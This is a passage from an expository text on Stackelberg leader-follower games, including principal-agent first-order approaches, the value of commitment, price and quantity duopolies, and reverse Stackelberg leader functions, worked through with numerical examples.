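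Inverting the response function avoids this error if the leader first rules out the follower actions it cannot induce. The follower's best response is never strictly between −0.957 and 0.957, whatever x the leader commits to. For y from 0.957 to 1, the formula gives the x that induces it, and the leader does best at y = 0.957. Responses near −1 are much worse for the leader.

Bai and colleagues instead keep the first-order condition but apply it only on one side of the jump. In this example, they restrict x to at most 1 and y to at least 0.5, where the condition gives exactly the follower's best response. They also prove general results about when such a restriction works. Choosing the restriction requires some knowledge of where the follower's best response jumps, so their results are more useful for checking a proposed optimum than for finding one.

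### Convexity assumptions that repair the approach

If the follower's payoff is concave in y and its action set is convex, any point where the payoff's derivative with respect to y is zero is a global maximum. The first-order condition therefore identifies exactly the follower's interior best responses. This holds even if the payoff is not strictly concave, but there may then be several best responses.

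In a principal-agent problem, concavity is harder to assume because the agent's payoff depends on the contract, which the principal has yet to choose. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gives two conditions on how effort affects results. The monotone likelihood ratio condition requires better results to be stronger evidence of high effort, and ensures that the best contract never pays less for a better result. The other condition requires the probability of a result no better than s, written F(s|a), to be convex in effort a for every s, so extra effort reduces the chance of poor results by less and less.

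To see why this works, number the possible results from worst to best, s1 to sn, and let v(s) be the agent's satisfaction with its pay after result s. Its expected satisfaction is

v(sn) − Σj [v(sj+1) − v(sj)] × F(sj|a), summing j from 1 to n − 1.

The differences in square brackets are never negative, because pay doesn't fall as results improve. Each F is convex in a, so subtracting it leaves a concave function. If the cost of effort is also convex, the agent's payoff is concave.

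The earlier contract example, with low, medium and high effort, fails because of its costs. Each step up in effort raised the chance of success by 0.3, but the first step cost 0.9 and the second only 0.3. With a payment of 2 for success, the agent gets 0.4 from low effort, 0.1 from medium and 0.4 from high, so its payoff is lowest at medium effort.

Rogerson's conditions are restrictive. In *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, LiCalzi and Spaeter noted that economists knew of only one nontrivial distribution that met both, and added two large families. In *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, Jewitt (1988) pointed out that the conditions don't work when the principal observes more than one relevant measure of performance.

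The approach can also work when the agent's payoff isn't concave, as long as the effort the principal intends is the agent's global best. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, show that this holds when the agent's alternative to the job is good enough, provided the agent is risk-averse enough and the distribution of output meets certain conditions. In one of their examples, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent starts with $50,000. The approach fails if the alternative is worth −$1,000 to the agent, but works for all the positive values they plot, up to $50,000.

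The first-order approach can fail when the agent has a poor alternative, because such an agent will accept a harsh contract that pays nothing unless output is high. The agent may then prefer to make no effort, which creates a second peak in its payoff. When the alternative is better, the principal has to offer more, and the contract starts paying at lower output. The peak at the intended effort then rises faster than the peak at low effort. The first-order approach is therefore more widely usable than Rogerson's conditions suggest, although Azevedo and Wolff also found failures when output followed a Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution.

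### Forcing a unique response

When the follower has several best responses, the leader can sometimes add a rule for choosing among them. In *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026) study leaders whose followers may have a range of equilibria after every commitment, so no small change in the commitment can single one out. The leader picks a strongly convex function φ and wants the equilibrium with the lowest φ. Using a technique called Tikhonov regularisation, it adds β × φ to each follower's cost, where β is a small positive number. The followers then have exactly one equilibrium, which converges to the one the leader wanted as β approaches zero.

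Suppose the follower's payoff is xy, the leader's is y − x, and the penalty is φ = (1 − y)². The follower now maximises xy − β(1 − y)², so it chooses y = 1 for every x, including zero. With the penalty, the leader's problem has a solution, which is to commit to x = 0 and get 1.

With φ = y², the follower's response is the smaller of x/(2β) and 1. For β below one half, the leader's best commitment is x = 2β, which gives it a payoff of 1 − 2β. This payoff approaches 1 as β shrinks. If the leader instead applied the selection rule directly, with no penalty, an indifferent follower would choose y = 0 at x = 0, and the leader would again have no best commitment. A selection rule therefore makes the follower's response unique but does not guarantee that the leader's problem has a solution. Cianchi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the leader's payoff is smooth once the selected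 response is substituted into it.

They also show why the leader needs to know the rule. In an example with two followers, a leader that adjusts its decision step by step may never settle if the followers keep switching between equilibria. If the followers select an equilibrium by a fixed rule and the leader ignores it, the leader settles on the wrong decision. When the leader accounts for the rule, it finds the optimum. In general, though, the leader's problem isn't convex even when the followers' response is unique, so their algorithm guarantees only that the leader approaches a point where its first-order condition holds.

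In *A regularization method for ill-posed bilevel optimization problems*, Bergounioux and Haddou (2018) use a penalized problem whose solutions approach those of the pessimistic problem.

Penalties can make the leader's optimum unique too. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, study a zero-sum game in which both players randomise over finitely many actions and the follower sees the action that the leader has drawn. In their application, the players are language models that write competing answers to a prompt. Each player has a reference strategy and pays a penalty for departing from it, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The follower then plays each action y with a probability proportional to

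(reference probability of y) × e^(u2/τ),

where τ is the weight on its penalty. The leader similarly shifts probability towards the actions after which the follower can achieve least.

The leader's optimum is unique because its expected payoff without the penalty is linear in its probabilities, and subtracting the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave. This linearity depends on the follower seeing the leader's actual action. If the follower saw only the probabilities, its response would depend on them, and the argument would no longer apply.

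A penalty also changes how the follower behaves when it isn't indifferent. If two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0 and its reference strategy gives them equal probability, the follower takes the worse action about 12 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and less than once in 20,000 plays at τ = 0.1. Even at the lower τ, it chooses between actions with equal payoffs in the proportions of its reference strategy.

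## What leading is worth to each player

When firm 1 leads in the quantity duopoly, its profit rises from 16 to 18 and firm 2's falls from 16 to 9. Leading does not always help the leader or hurt the follower. In some games the leader gains nothing by moving first, and in others a leader that cannot randomise does worse than in simultaneous play. In many markets the follower earns more than the leader.

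### The Nash strategy as a fallback

Suppose the follower has exactly one best response to every commitment, and let (x*, y*) be any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the leader commits to x*, the follower plays y*, its only best response to x*. The leader can therefore get its payoff from that equilibrium, and it gets more if another commitment is better. This holds for every Nash equilibrium, so the leader gets at least its best Nash equilibrium payoff.

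The argument needs more care when the follower has several best responses to x*. That is normal in games with mixed strategies, because a player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent among the actions it uses. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an example in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2018):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
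| **Bottom** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one half and get 2.5. If player 1 commits to the same mixture, player 2 is indifferent, and player 1 gets 3.5 if player 2 plays Left. Player 1 can make Left strictly better for player 2 by moving 0.01 of probability to Bottom, which lowers player 1's own payoff by only 0.01. So a leader can gain while playing almost exactly its Nash strategy. In simultaneous play, player 2 has to mix evenly because player 1 would otherwise be unwilling to randomise, but a leader is already committed to its mixture.

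Leonardos and Melolidakis show that this kind of gain is available in every generic game with a Nash equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, unless the leader's equilibrium strategy is also its maximin strategy. A maximin strategy guarantees a player the most whatever the other player does.

von Stengel and Zamir proved the general theorem for finite games with mixed commitment. The leader's lowest payoff in a subgame perfect equilibrium is at least its lowest Nash payoff, and its highest is at least the highest. In a generic game the leader has only one such payoff, so it does at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium.

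In other games the theorem guarantees less. Suppose the follower gets 1 whatever happens, and the leader gets −1 or 2 from Top and −2 or 0 from Bottom, depending on what the follower does. Top is better for the leader whichever the follower chooses, so the leader's Nash equilibrium payoffs range from −1 to 2. The leader's payoffs from leading cover the same range, so the leader can count on only −1.

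### Comparison with correlated equilibria

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, given that the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case, in which one player's recommendation reveals nothing about the other's.

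The game of chicken shows what a mediator can add:

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator never recommends that both go, and picks each of the other three outcomes with probability one third. A player told to yield knows that the other player is equally likely to yield or go, so it expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from going. A player told to go knows that the other will yield, so it does better by going. Both players therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium with equal payoffs gives each player about 4.67.

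A leader gets 7 by committing to Go. More generally, a leader can match its payoff in any correlated equilibrium. It can pick the recommendation to the follower that pays the leader most and commit to the mixture of its own actions that goes with it. In this game, that recommendation is Yield, which comes with an even mixture of Yield and Go by the leader and pays the leader 6.5. For the same reason, private recommendations to a single follower don't raise what a leader can get. The leader doesn't need a mediator, but the follower might benefit from one, because it gets 5 on average with a mediator and 2 when the other player leads.

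### Why pure commitment can hurt

In matching pennies, a leader that must commit to heads or tails always loses a dollar, while simultaneous play gives it zero on average. It can't fall back on its Nash strategy, because that strategy is a coin toss and it can only commit to one side. If a game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies and the follower's best responses are unique, a leader limited to pure commitments can still get at least its payoff in that equilibrium.

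Besides preventing such losses, mixed commitment can increase the leader's gains. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in a generic finite game, a pure commitment can be optimal only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. Suppose row i is the optimal commitment and column j is the follower's only best response to it. If the leader moves a little probability from i to any other row, the follower still plays j. Since i is optimal, this change cannot raise the leader's payoff. No row is therefore better than i against j, so i and j form a Nash equilibrium. A pure commitment can still give the leader more than any Nash equilibrium does, but some mixed commitment will then give it even more.

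In the U/D game, for example, the leader gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium, 2 by committing to D and 2.5 by committing to a mixed strategy. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, propose separate measures for the benefits of pure and mixed commitment. The quantity duopoly doesn't fit the pattern, because any change in the leader's output, however small, changes the follower's response.

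### When commitment has no value

In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is always the action that is worst for the leader. The most a leader can get is therefore its maximin payoff. A player can also guarantee itself that payoff in simultaneous play, and leading is worth at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, so

maximin payoff ≤ Nash payoff ≤ payoff from leading.

When the smallest and largest of the three values are equal, the middle one equals them too. The same holds when the other player leads, so in a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies it doesn't matter who moves first.

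Leonardos and Melolidakis extend this to weakly unilaterally competitive games. In these games, when a player changes strategy and raises its own payoff, the other player's payoff never rises, and if the change leaves its own payoff the same, the other's also stays the same. The payoffs need not sum to zero, but the follower's best response is still the worst one for the leader.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet studied another class of games in which commitment has no value, for a different reason. Suppose each player only wanted to make the other's payoff as low as possible. If some equilibrium of that hostile game is Pareto-optimal in the original one (no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less), neither player gains by leading. Each player gets its maximin payoff at this outcome. A follower that best-responds never gets less than its maximin payoff, so any gain for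 the leader would leave the follower at least as well off, which Pareto optimality rules out.

When the Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, commitment can be worth a great deal. In the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The best response to any number above 2 is to name one less, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2, as they would if each only wanted to hurt the other.

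In the Traveler's Dilemma, the leader's best commitment is to name 100, 99 or 97 with probability one third each. The follower's best responses are then 97, 98 and 99. If the follower names 99, both players get 98⅓ on average, instead of the 2 they get in the Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that people in experiments behave much more like this than like the equilibrium. This counts against the Nash prediction, but it is weak evidence for leadership, since nobody in the usual experiment commits first.

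The traveler's dilemma also shows that some mediators can give a player more than leading can. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player has to decide whether to obey before hearing the mediator's recommendation, which makes obedience easier to sustain. A mediator who tosses a coin and tells both players to name 100 or both to name 98 gives each of them 99 on average, more than a leader can get.

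Two games can have the same best responses, and therefore the same Nash equilibria, and still differ in what leading is worth. Another of the examples by Leonardos and Melolidakis has these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

Top is better for the leader in both columns, so the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. By committing to Top with probability one third, the leader can induce the follower to play Right and get 9⅓. If we subtract 8 from both of the leader's payoffs in the right column, Top is still better by the same margins and the Nash equilibrium still gives the leader 3, but inducing Right would give it only 1⅓. The leader's best commitment is then Top, which gives it the same 3 as the equilibrium. The value of leading depends on how much the leader cares which action the follower takes,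 and we can't infer that from a player's best responses.

### Three or more players

When there are several followers, they play a game among themselves after the leader commits, and that game may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two friends each choose between café A and café B and care only about meeting each other. A third player also chooses a café, and gets 0 if both friends are at the other one and 1 otherwise.

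If all three choose simultaneously, the friends may both go to A, both go to B, or each toss a coin. The third player's best response gives it 1 in the first two cases and ¾ in the last. If the third player leads, the friends may plan to meet at whichever café it is less likely to visit, which is an equilibrium between them whatever the leader commits to. The leader then does best by choosing each café with equal probability. This gives it ½, less than it gets in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

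With one follower, the leader could escape a bad response by changing its probabilities slightly. That doesn't work here, because neither friend wants to change cafés alone, so the leader is not guaranteed a Nash payoff. It could still get one if the friends happened to choose the equilibrium it hoped for, and under that optimistic assumption it loses nothing by leading.

Leading can also matter in a zero-sum game with three players, because one follower can gain at the other's expense instead of the leader's. In *Analysis of dynamic symmetric three-players zero-sum game*, Tanaka (2019) studies three firms that each maximise their own profit minus the average profit of the other two. The leader produces the same amount as in simultaneous play when all three firms have the same costs, but generally not when costs differ. If the price is 12 minus total output, and producing x units costs the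 leader x² and each follower 2x², Tanaka's formulas give the leader an output of about 2.62 units, compared with 2.59 in simultaneous play.

### Leading and following in a price duopoly

A player that gains by leading may gain even more by following. The clearest example is a market in which firms set prices. Basar compared the two roles in *On the relative leadership property of Stackelberg strategies* (1973), published the same year as Simaan and Cruz's general treatment.

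Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical goods and have no costs. Firm 1 sells 12 − 2·p1 + p2 units and firm 2 sells 12 − 2·p2 + p1, so each firm sells more when the other charges more. Firm 1's profit is p1 × (12 − 2·p1 + p2), which is highest at

p1 = 3 + p2/4,

and firm 2's response has the same form. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 4. If firm 1 leads, it substitutes firm 2's response into its own profit, which becomes p1 × (15 − 1.75·p1). This peaks at p1 = 30/7, or about 4.29.

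| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, choosing simultaneously | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Leader | 4.29 | 7.5 | 32.14 |
| Follower | 4.07 | 8.14 | 33.15 |

Both firms earn more than in simultaneous play, but the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader. If firm 2 matched the leader's price of 4.29, each would earn 33.06. Firm 2 prefers to undercut, which raises its profit to 33.15 and lowers the leader's to 32.14. The leader still earns more than the 32 it could have earned by committing to a price of 4. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives this argument for identical firms in general. The argument requires the response function to be flatter than the 45-degree line, so that the follower raises its price by less than the leader does. In the paper's linear model, each firm prefers following to leading, and leading to choosing simultaneously,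 even when the firms' costs differ.

### Why the slope of the response matters

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, when two identical players move in turn, the first does better than the second if response functions slope downward and worse if they slope upward. In 1986, Steve Dowrick studied which of the two roles firms prefer.

A leader departs from its Nash action to move the follower's action in a direction that benefits the leader. In the quantity duopoly, each firm wants the other to produce less. Responses slope downward, so the leader produces more, which hurts the follower. In the price duopoly, each firm wants the other to charge more, and because responses slope upward, the leader raises its own price, which helps the follower. In both cases, the leader gives up some profit by not best-responding to the follower's action, whereas the follower plays its best response.

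It is the slope that matters here, not whether firms set prices or quantities. Suppose the two goods are complements, such as printers and ink, so that a higher price for one reduces sales of the other. Firm 1 then sells 12 − 2·p1 − p2 units and responds with p1 = 3 − p2/4. The order of the profits reverses:

| Market | Slope of response | Leader | Simultaneous | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | −½ | 18 | 16 | 9 |
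| Prices, similar goods | +¼ | 32.14 | 32 | 33.15 |
| Prices, complements | −¼ | 11.57 | 11.52 | 11.11 |

In each of these markets, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. Von Stengel (2010) proved in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that this holds for any symmetric duopoly game with a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, provided that a player's payoff along its own response function always rises, or always falls, as the other player's action increases.

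To see why, let f(x) be the most a player can earn when the other takes action x, and suppose f rises with x, as it does for prices. A leader that commits below the Nash action x* leaves the follower with less than f(x*), which is the simultaneous payoff. Now suppose the leader commits to some x above x*. If the response function is continuous, the follower's response y is lower than x, because the response function meets the 45-degree line only at x*. The leader faces y and earns at most f(y), while the follower faces x and earns f(x), which is more. When f falls with x, as it does for quantities, the same argument works with the directions reversed. (If the leader's best commitment is x* itself, all the payoffs are equal.)

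So in such games, if leading makes any difference, either both players prefer to lead or both prefer to follow. The result doesn't require best responses to slope the same way everywhere, but the argument depends on symmetry.

Private information can reverse the leader's advantage in a quantity duopoly. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), the leader knows something about demand that the follower doesn't. A high output would suggest that demand is strong and encourage the follower to produce more, so the leader cuts its output to make demand look weak. The follower can still work out what the leader knows, but if the leader produced more, the follower would think the leader was more optimistic about demand than it is. The follower is better off than the leader over a wide range of parameters. The fallback argument doesn't cover this case, because the follower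 responds to what the leader's output reveals as well as to the output itself.

### Follower payoffs in finite games

A follower that best-responds always gets at least its maximin payoff, but it can get more or less than in simultaneous play. For generic games with two actions per player, Leonardos and Melolidakis determine when it gets less. If the leader's optimal commitment is also one of its Nash strategies, the follower gets its payoff from a Nash equilibrium that uses that strategy. That equilibrium may be the follower's worst, as in chicken, where it gets 2.

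The follower can get less than in every Nash equilibrium only if the leader puts some probability on a strictly dominated action. The game then has a single Nash equilibrium, and the follower gets less than its payoff there exactly when that payoff is above its maximin payoff. In the U/D game, the follower gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium but only its maximin payoff of ½ when the other player leads. In the game where the leader commits to Top with probability one third, the follower's Nash payoff of 3 equals its maximin payoff, and it gets 6⅓ when the other player leads. Leonardos and Melolidakis leave open the corresponding conditions for larger games.

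## When the leader announces a rule instead of an action

In the quantity duopoly, firm 1 can't reach the outputs (4, 2) by fixing its own output, although both firms would earn more there than at (6, 3). But suppose firm 1 announces that it will make twice whatever firm 2 makes. Firm 2's profit is then

q2 × (12 − 2 × q2 − q2) = q2 × (12 − 3 × q2),

which peaks at q2 = 2. Firm 1 makes 4 units, the price is 6, and the firms earn 24 and 12.

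The leader can announce a rule, called a leader function, that assigns a leader action γ(y) to each follower action y. The leader first commits to γ, the follower then chooses y, and the leader has to respond with γ(y). The follower chooses y to maximise u2(γ(y), y), and the leader chooses the rule that gives it the best result. Fixing an action is the special case in which γ is constant.

*Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) lists the names that different fields use for this model, including reverse Stackelberg game, inverse Stackelberg game and incentive problem. The model's applications include road tolls and electricity prices.

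### What a rule can achieve

When firm 1 fixes its output, it can reach only the points on firm 2's response line. A rule can reach a whole region, because the leader can make every follower action except one unattractive. The only limit is the payoff that the follower can guarantee itself when the leader responds to its action in the most damaging way:

L = max over y of [ min over x of u2(x, y) ].

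No rule can hold the follower below L, because the y that attains this maximum pays at least L whatever the leader does next. Now take any outcome (x*, y*) that pays the follower at least L, and let the leader announce this rule:

γ(y*) = x*, and for any other y, γ(y) = the x that is worst for the follower given y.

A follower that deviates from y* gets the lowest payoff available at its new action, which is never more than L, so y* is a best response. It is the only best response if the outcome gives the follower more than L, but there may be a tie if the outcome gives exactly L. An optimistic leader can therefore obtain any outcome in which u2 is at least L, and it picks the one it likes most.

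The mathematician Yuri Germeier studied this model in the Soviet Union. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Game with a hierarchy structure* gives the result for a leader that cannot count on the follower to break ties in its favour. This leader can get a payoff arbitrarily close to the larger of two numbers. The first is the highest leader payoff among outcomes that give the follower strictly more than L. The second is the leader's payoff from a rule that punishes every follower action except those that guarantee the follower L, and responds to each of those in the way that is best for the leader. The leader has to assume that the follower will pick whichever of the unpunished actions suits the leader least.

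In the earlier game with U and D, the leader could announce that it will play U after R and D after L. The follower then gets 0 either way. If it plays R, the leader gets 3, compared with 2.5 from the best mixed commitment. The leader can break the tie by playing D one time in a hundred after R, so that playing R gives the follower 0.01 and the leader 2.99 on average.

The follower's guarantee here is lower than its maximin payoff of ½ in the same game. The leader responds to the action the follower actually takes, so the follower can no longer protect itself by randomising. In matching pennies, a leader with a rule would win every time.

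### Promises and threats in the duopoly

Firm 1 can always make 12 units and push the price to zero, so firm 2 can't guarantee itself more than zero. Every pair of outputs in the square pays firm 2 at least that much, so an optimistic firm 1 can have any of them. It would choose the monopoly outcome, (6, 0), by announcing that it will make 6 units if firm 2 makes none and 12 otherwise. Firm 1 earns 36 if firm 2 stays out, but firm 2 has no reason to stay out because it earns nothing whatever it does. To give firm 2 a reason to comply, firm 1 could instead announce that it will make 5.99 units if firm 2 makes exactly 0.01 and 12 otherwise. Firm 2 would then earn 0.06 by complying, and firm 1 would earn 35.94.

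The doubling rule and the flooding rule are hard to believe for different reasons. Once firm 2 has made 2 units, firm 1 would rather make 5 than the 4 its rule requires, because it would earn 25 instead of 24. Firm 2's profit would fall from 12 to 10. So the doubling rule includes a promise of restraint, which firm 1 has to keep every time the rule works. It also includes a threat to make 8 units if firm 2 makes 4, which would leave firm 1 with no profit when it could earn 16 by making 4.

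If firm 2 stays out, the flooding rule has firm 1 make 6 units, which is its best output anyway. But firm 2 stays out only because of the threat to flood the market. If firm 2 made 3 units, firm 1 would have to give up 20.25 in profit to carry out that threat.

If firm 2 believed neither rule, it would expect firm 1 to respond to its output as profitably as possible. Firm 2 would then make 6 units, leaving firm 1 with the follower's profit of 9. Firm 1 takes this risk by waiting for firm 2 to act before setting its own output.

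### Proportional rules

The flooding rule also has a practical weakness, because firm 1's output jumps from 6 to 12 as soon as firm 2 makes anything. If firm 1 misread firm 2's output even slightly, it might flood the market when firm 2 had made nothing. Under the doubling rule, a small misreading changes firm 1's output only slightly.

More generally, firm 1 could announce that it will make k units for each unit firm 2 makes. (Where this would require more than 12 units, it makes 12, and the price is zero either way.) Firm 2 then makes 6/(1 + k) units:

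| k | Outputs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 and 1 | 30 | 6 |
| 11 | 5.5 and 0.5 | 33 | 3 |

Under a proportional rule, firm 2 gets a fixed share of the joint profit, so it chooses the output that maximizes joint profit. Total output is therefore always 6, the monopoly level. If firm 1 matches firm 2's output, it earns 18, the same as when it fixes its output at 6, and firm 2 earns twice as much as before.

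As k rises, firm 1's profit approaches 36, but no continuous rule achieves exactly 36. If a continuous rule sets firm 1's output at 6 units when firm 2 makes none, it must set it at nearly 6 when firm 2 makes very little. The price then stays close to 6, so firm 2 can profit by producing a small amount.

### When an affine rule is enough

The doubling rule is affine, which means that its graph is a straight line. An affine rule that aims at the outcome (x*, y*) has the form

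γ(y) = x* + B × (y − y*).

Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016), in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games*, ask when such a rule can make y* the follower's only best response. Consider the set of outcomes that the follower likes at least as much as the target. The line has to touch this set at the target and nowhere else, since the follower can move to any point on the line. If the follower's payoff is smooth, the line must be tangent to the follower's indifference curve, so

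B = −(∂u2/∂y) / (∂u2/∂x), evaluated at (x*, y*).

At (4, 2), firm 2's profit rises by 4 per unit of its own output and falls by 2 per unit of firm 1's output, at the margin. B is therefore 4/2 = 2, which gives the doubling rule. At (6, 3), firm 2 is already making its best response, so the numerator is zero and the rule is a fixed output of 6. At (6, 0), no affine rule works, because firm 1's output cannot affect the profit of a firm that makes nothing, so the denominator is zero.

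Earlier results assumed that the follower's payoff was smooth and that its preferred set was strictly curved at the target. Groot and colleagues allow corners and non-convex sets, but assume that the target is an exposed point of the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the preferred set. This means that some line, or a plane in higher dimensions, touches the hull only at the target. When the leader and the follower can each choose any real number, an affine rule exists exactly when at least one such line is not vertical, because a vertical line would not assign a leader action to every follower action.

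If the follower's preferred set has a hollow and the target lies inside it, a straight line through the target may run into the set again on either side, and the follower would then move to one of those points. Groot and colleagues find targets of this kind when the follower's cost is the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. A leader that controls several variables can sometimes avoid this by choosing a line that passes beside the set. It may also have many affine rules to choose from, and can pick one that limits the damage from small errors by the follower.

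Limits on the leader's actions can rule out a linear rule that would otherwise work. For example, a line with the right slope at the target may require a negative output after some other follower action. The leader therefore has to check that the rule is feasible for every action the follower could take.

Finding the best rule is at least as hard as finding the best fixed action, which is a special case, and Groot and colleagues show that the general problem is strongly NP-hard. The usual approach is to choose a target first and then look for a rule that induces it, in the same order as the inversion method. The 2012 survey has an example in which each player minimises a cost:

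leader's cost = (y − 5)² + x²

follower's cost = x² + y² − xy

The leader's ideal outcome is x = 0 and y = 5. If the leader fixes x, the follower responds with y = x/2. The leader then does best at x = 2, where the costs are 20 for the leader and 3 for the follower. If the leader instead announces the rule x = 2y − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3y² − 30y + 100, which is lowest at y = 5, where the rule sets x = 0. The leader's cost falls to 0 and the follower's rises to 25.

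The follower accepts this because every other action would give it a higher cost. At y = 1, for example, the rule sets x to −8, and the follower's cost is 73. Both firms gained from the doubling rule, but here the leader gains while the follower loses heavily. Groot and colleagues note that the agent in contract theory can usually refuse a bad offer, while the follower in models of reverse Stackelberg games usually can't. If the follower could refuse, the leader would have to offer it at least what it could earn by doing so.

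### Paying for the response

A leader can also fix its own action and offer the follower a payment that depends on what the follower does. This payment rule is a leader function that sets an amount of money instead of an action. Unlike the rules above, it can only reward, so the follower always gets at least what it would earn by best-responding to the leader's fixed action.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to price a response. If the leader commits to x and wants the follower to play y, it has to pay the amount that the follower gives up by not best-responding:

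max over y′ of u2(x, y′) − u2(x, y).

In the duopoly, suppose firm 1 commits to 6 units and wants firm 2 to make none. Firm 2 could earn 9 by making 3 units, so firm 1 has to pay it 9 to stay out, and keeps 27 of its 36. Firm 1 can do better by committing to 7.2 units. The extra output lowers its profit before the payment to 34.56, but also lowers the value of firm 2's best alternative to 5.76, so firm 1 keeps 28.8. Firm 1 again has to be bound by its commitment, because once firm 2 has stayed out, firm 1 would rather make 6 units and keep the payment.

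| Firm 1 commits to | Outputs | Payment to firm 2 | Firm 1 gets | Firm 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed output | 6 and 3 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| The doubling rule | 4 and 2 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| A fixed output and a payment | 7.2 and 0 | 5.76 | 28.8 | 5.76 |
| The flooding rule | 6 and 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Payments did not help the leader in the game with U and D, but they can be useful together with a mixed strategy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example that, with the follower's actions relabelled, has these payoffs:

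| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1, −2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the outcome Bottom and Right. Without payments, the follower never strictly prefers Right to Middle, and the leader gets at most 0. If the leader commits to Bottom with certainty, it must pay the follower 2 to play Right, and again gets 0. But the leader can do better by playing Top with probability one third and promising to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Right. The follower then expects ⅔ from each of its actions, and the leader expects ⅓ if the follower plays Right. The chance of Top makes Left less attractive, and the payment makes Right as good as Middle.

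With two players, the leader can find its best combination of strategy and payments in polynomial time. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard if the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, even when the leader has only one action and so can influence them only by paying. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit one after another, so the first follower leads the next. With three players, this version can be solved in polynomial time if they commit to pure actions, but it is NP-hard if they can commit to mixed strategies.

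The leader can also make a very small payment instead of relying on the optimistic assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Under the flooding rule, firm 1 could offer 0.01 to firm 2 for making nothing and keep 35.99. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives this as a general property of games with leader functions.

### Rules that respond to rules

If the leader can announce a rule, the follower might plan one too. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case:

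| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the leader commits to an action, or to a probability for each action, the follower therefore defects and the leader gets at most 1. If the leader instead promises to copy the follower, the follower gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates and the leader also gets 2.

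In 1971 Nigel Howard published a theory of metagames, in which both players choose rules. Player 2 picks one of four responses to player 1's action: always cooperate, always defect, copy, or do the opposite. Player 1 has 16 possible rules, each assigning an action to each of these four responses. One is to cooperate only if player 2 copies. Against this rule, player 2 gets 2 from copying, 1 from always defecting, and 0 from either of the others. Player 1 has no reason to change its rule either, since defecting against a copier would give it 1 instead of 2. The two rules form a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

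Unconditional defection by both players is also an equilibrium of the same metagame. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, described the metagame solution as "descriptive, not normative". It explains how cooperation could be stable but is not a recommendation to cooperate.

Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, reviews a later approach that Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel built on Howard's work. The approach needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes. An outcome can be stable if, for every switch that would benefit a player, some other player has a profitable response that would leave the switcher no better off than before. Mutual cooperation passes this test because a player who switches to defection would give the other a reason to defect too. The objection to conjectural variations also applies here, because players in a game with one simultaneous choice can't see a switch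 and respond to it.

Howard's result changes if player 1 can bind itself to its rule before player 2 chooses. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium outcome, because player 2's best response to the rule is to copy. Germeier's theory includes this game as the next step after simple leader functions. The leader announces how it will respond to the follower's plan, the follower chooses a plan, and the leader acts. The plan then determines the follower's action, so the follower again acts last.

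This gives the follower more protection than it had against a simple rule. It can plan to best-respond to whatever the leader does, which guarantees it at least

min over x of [ max over y of u2(x, y) ].

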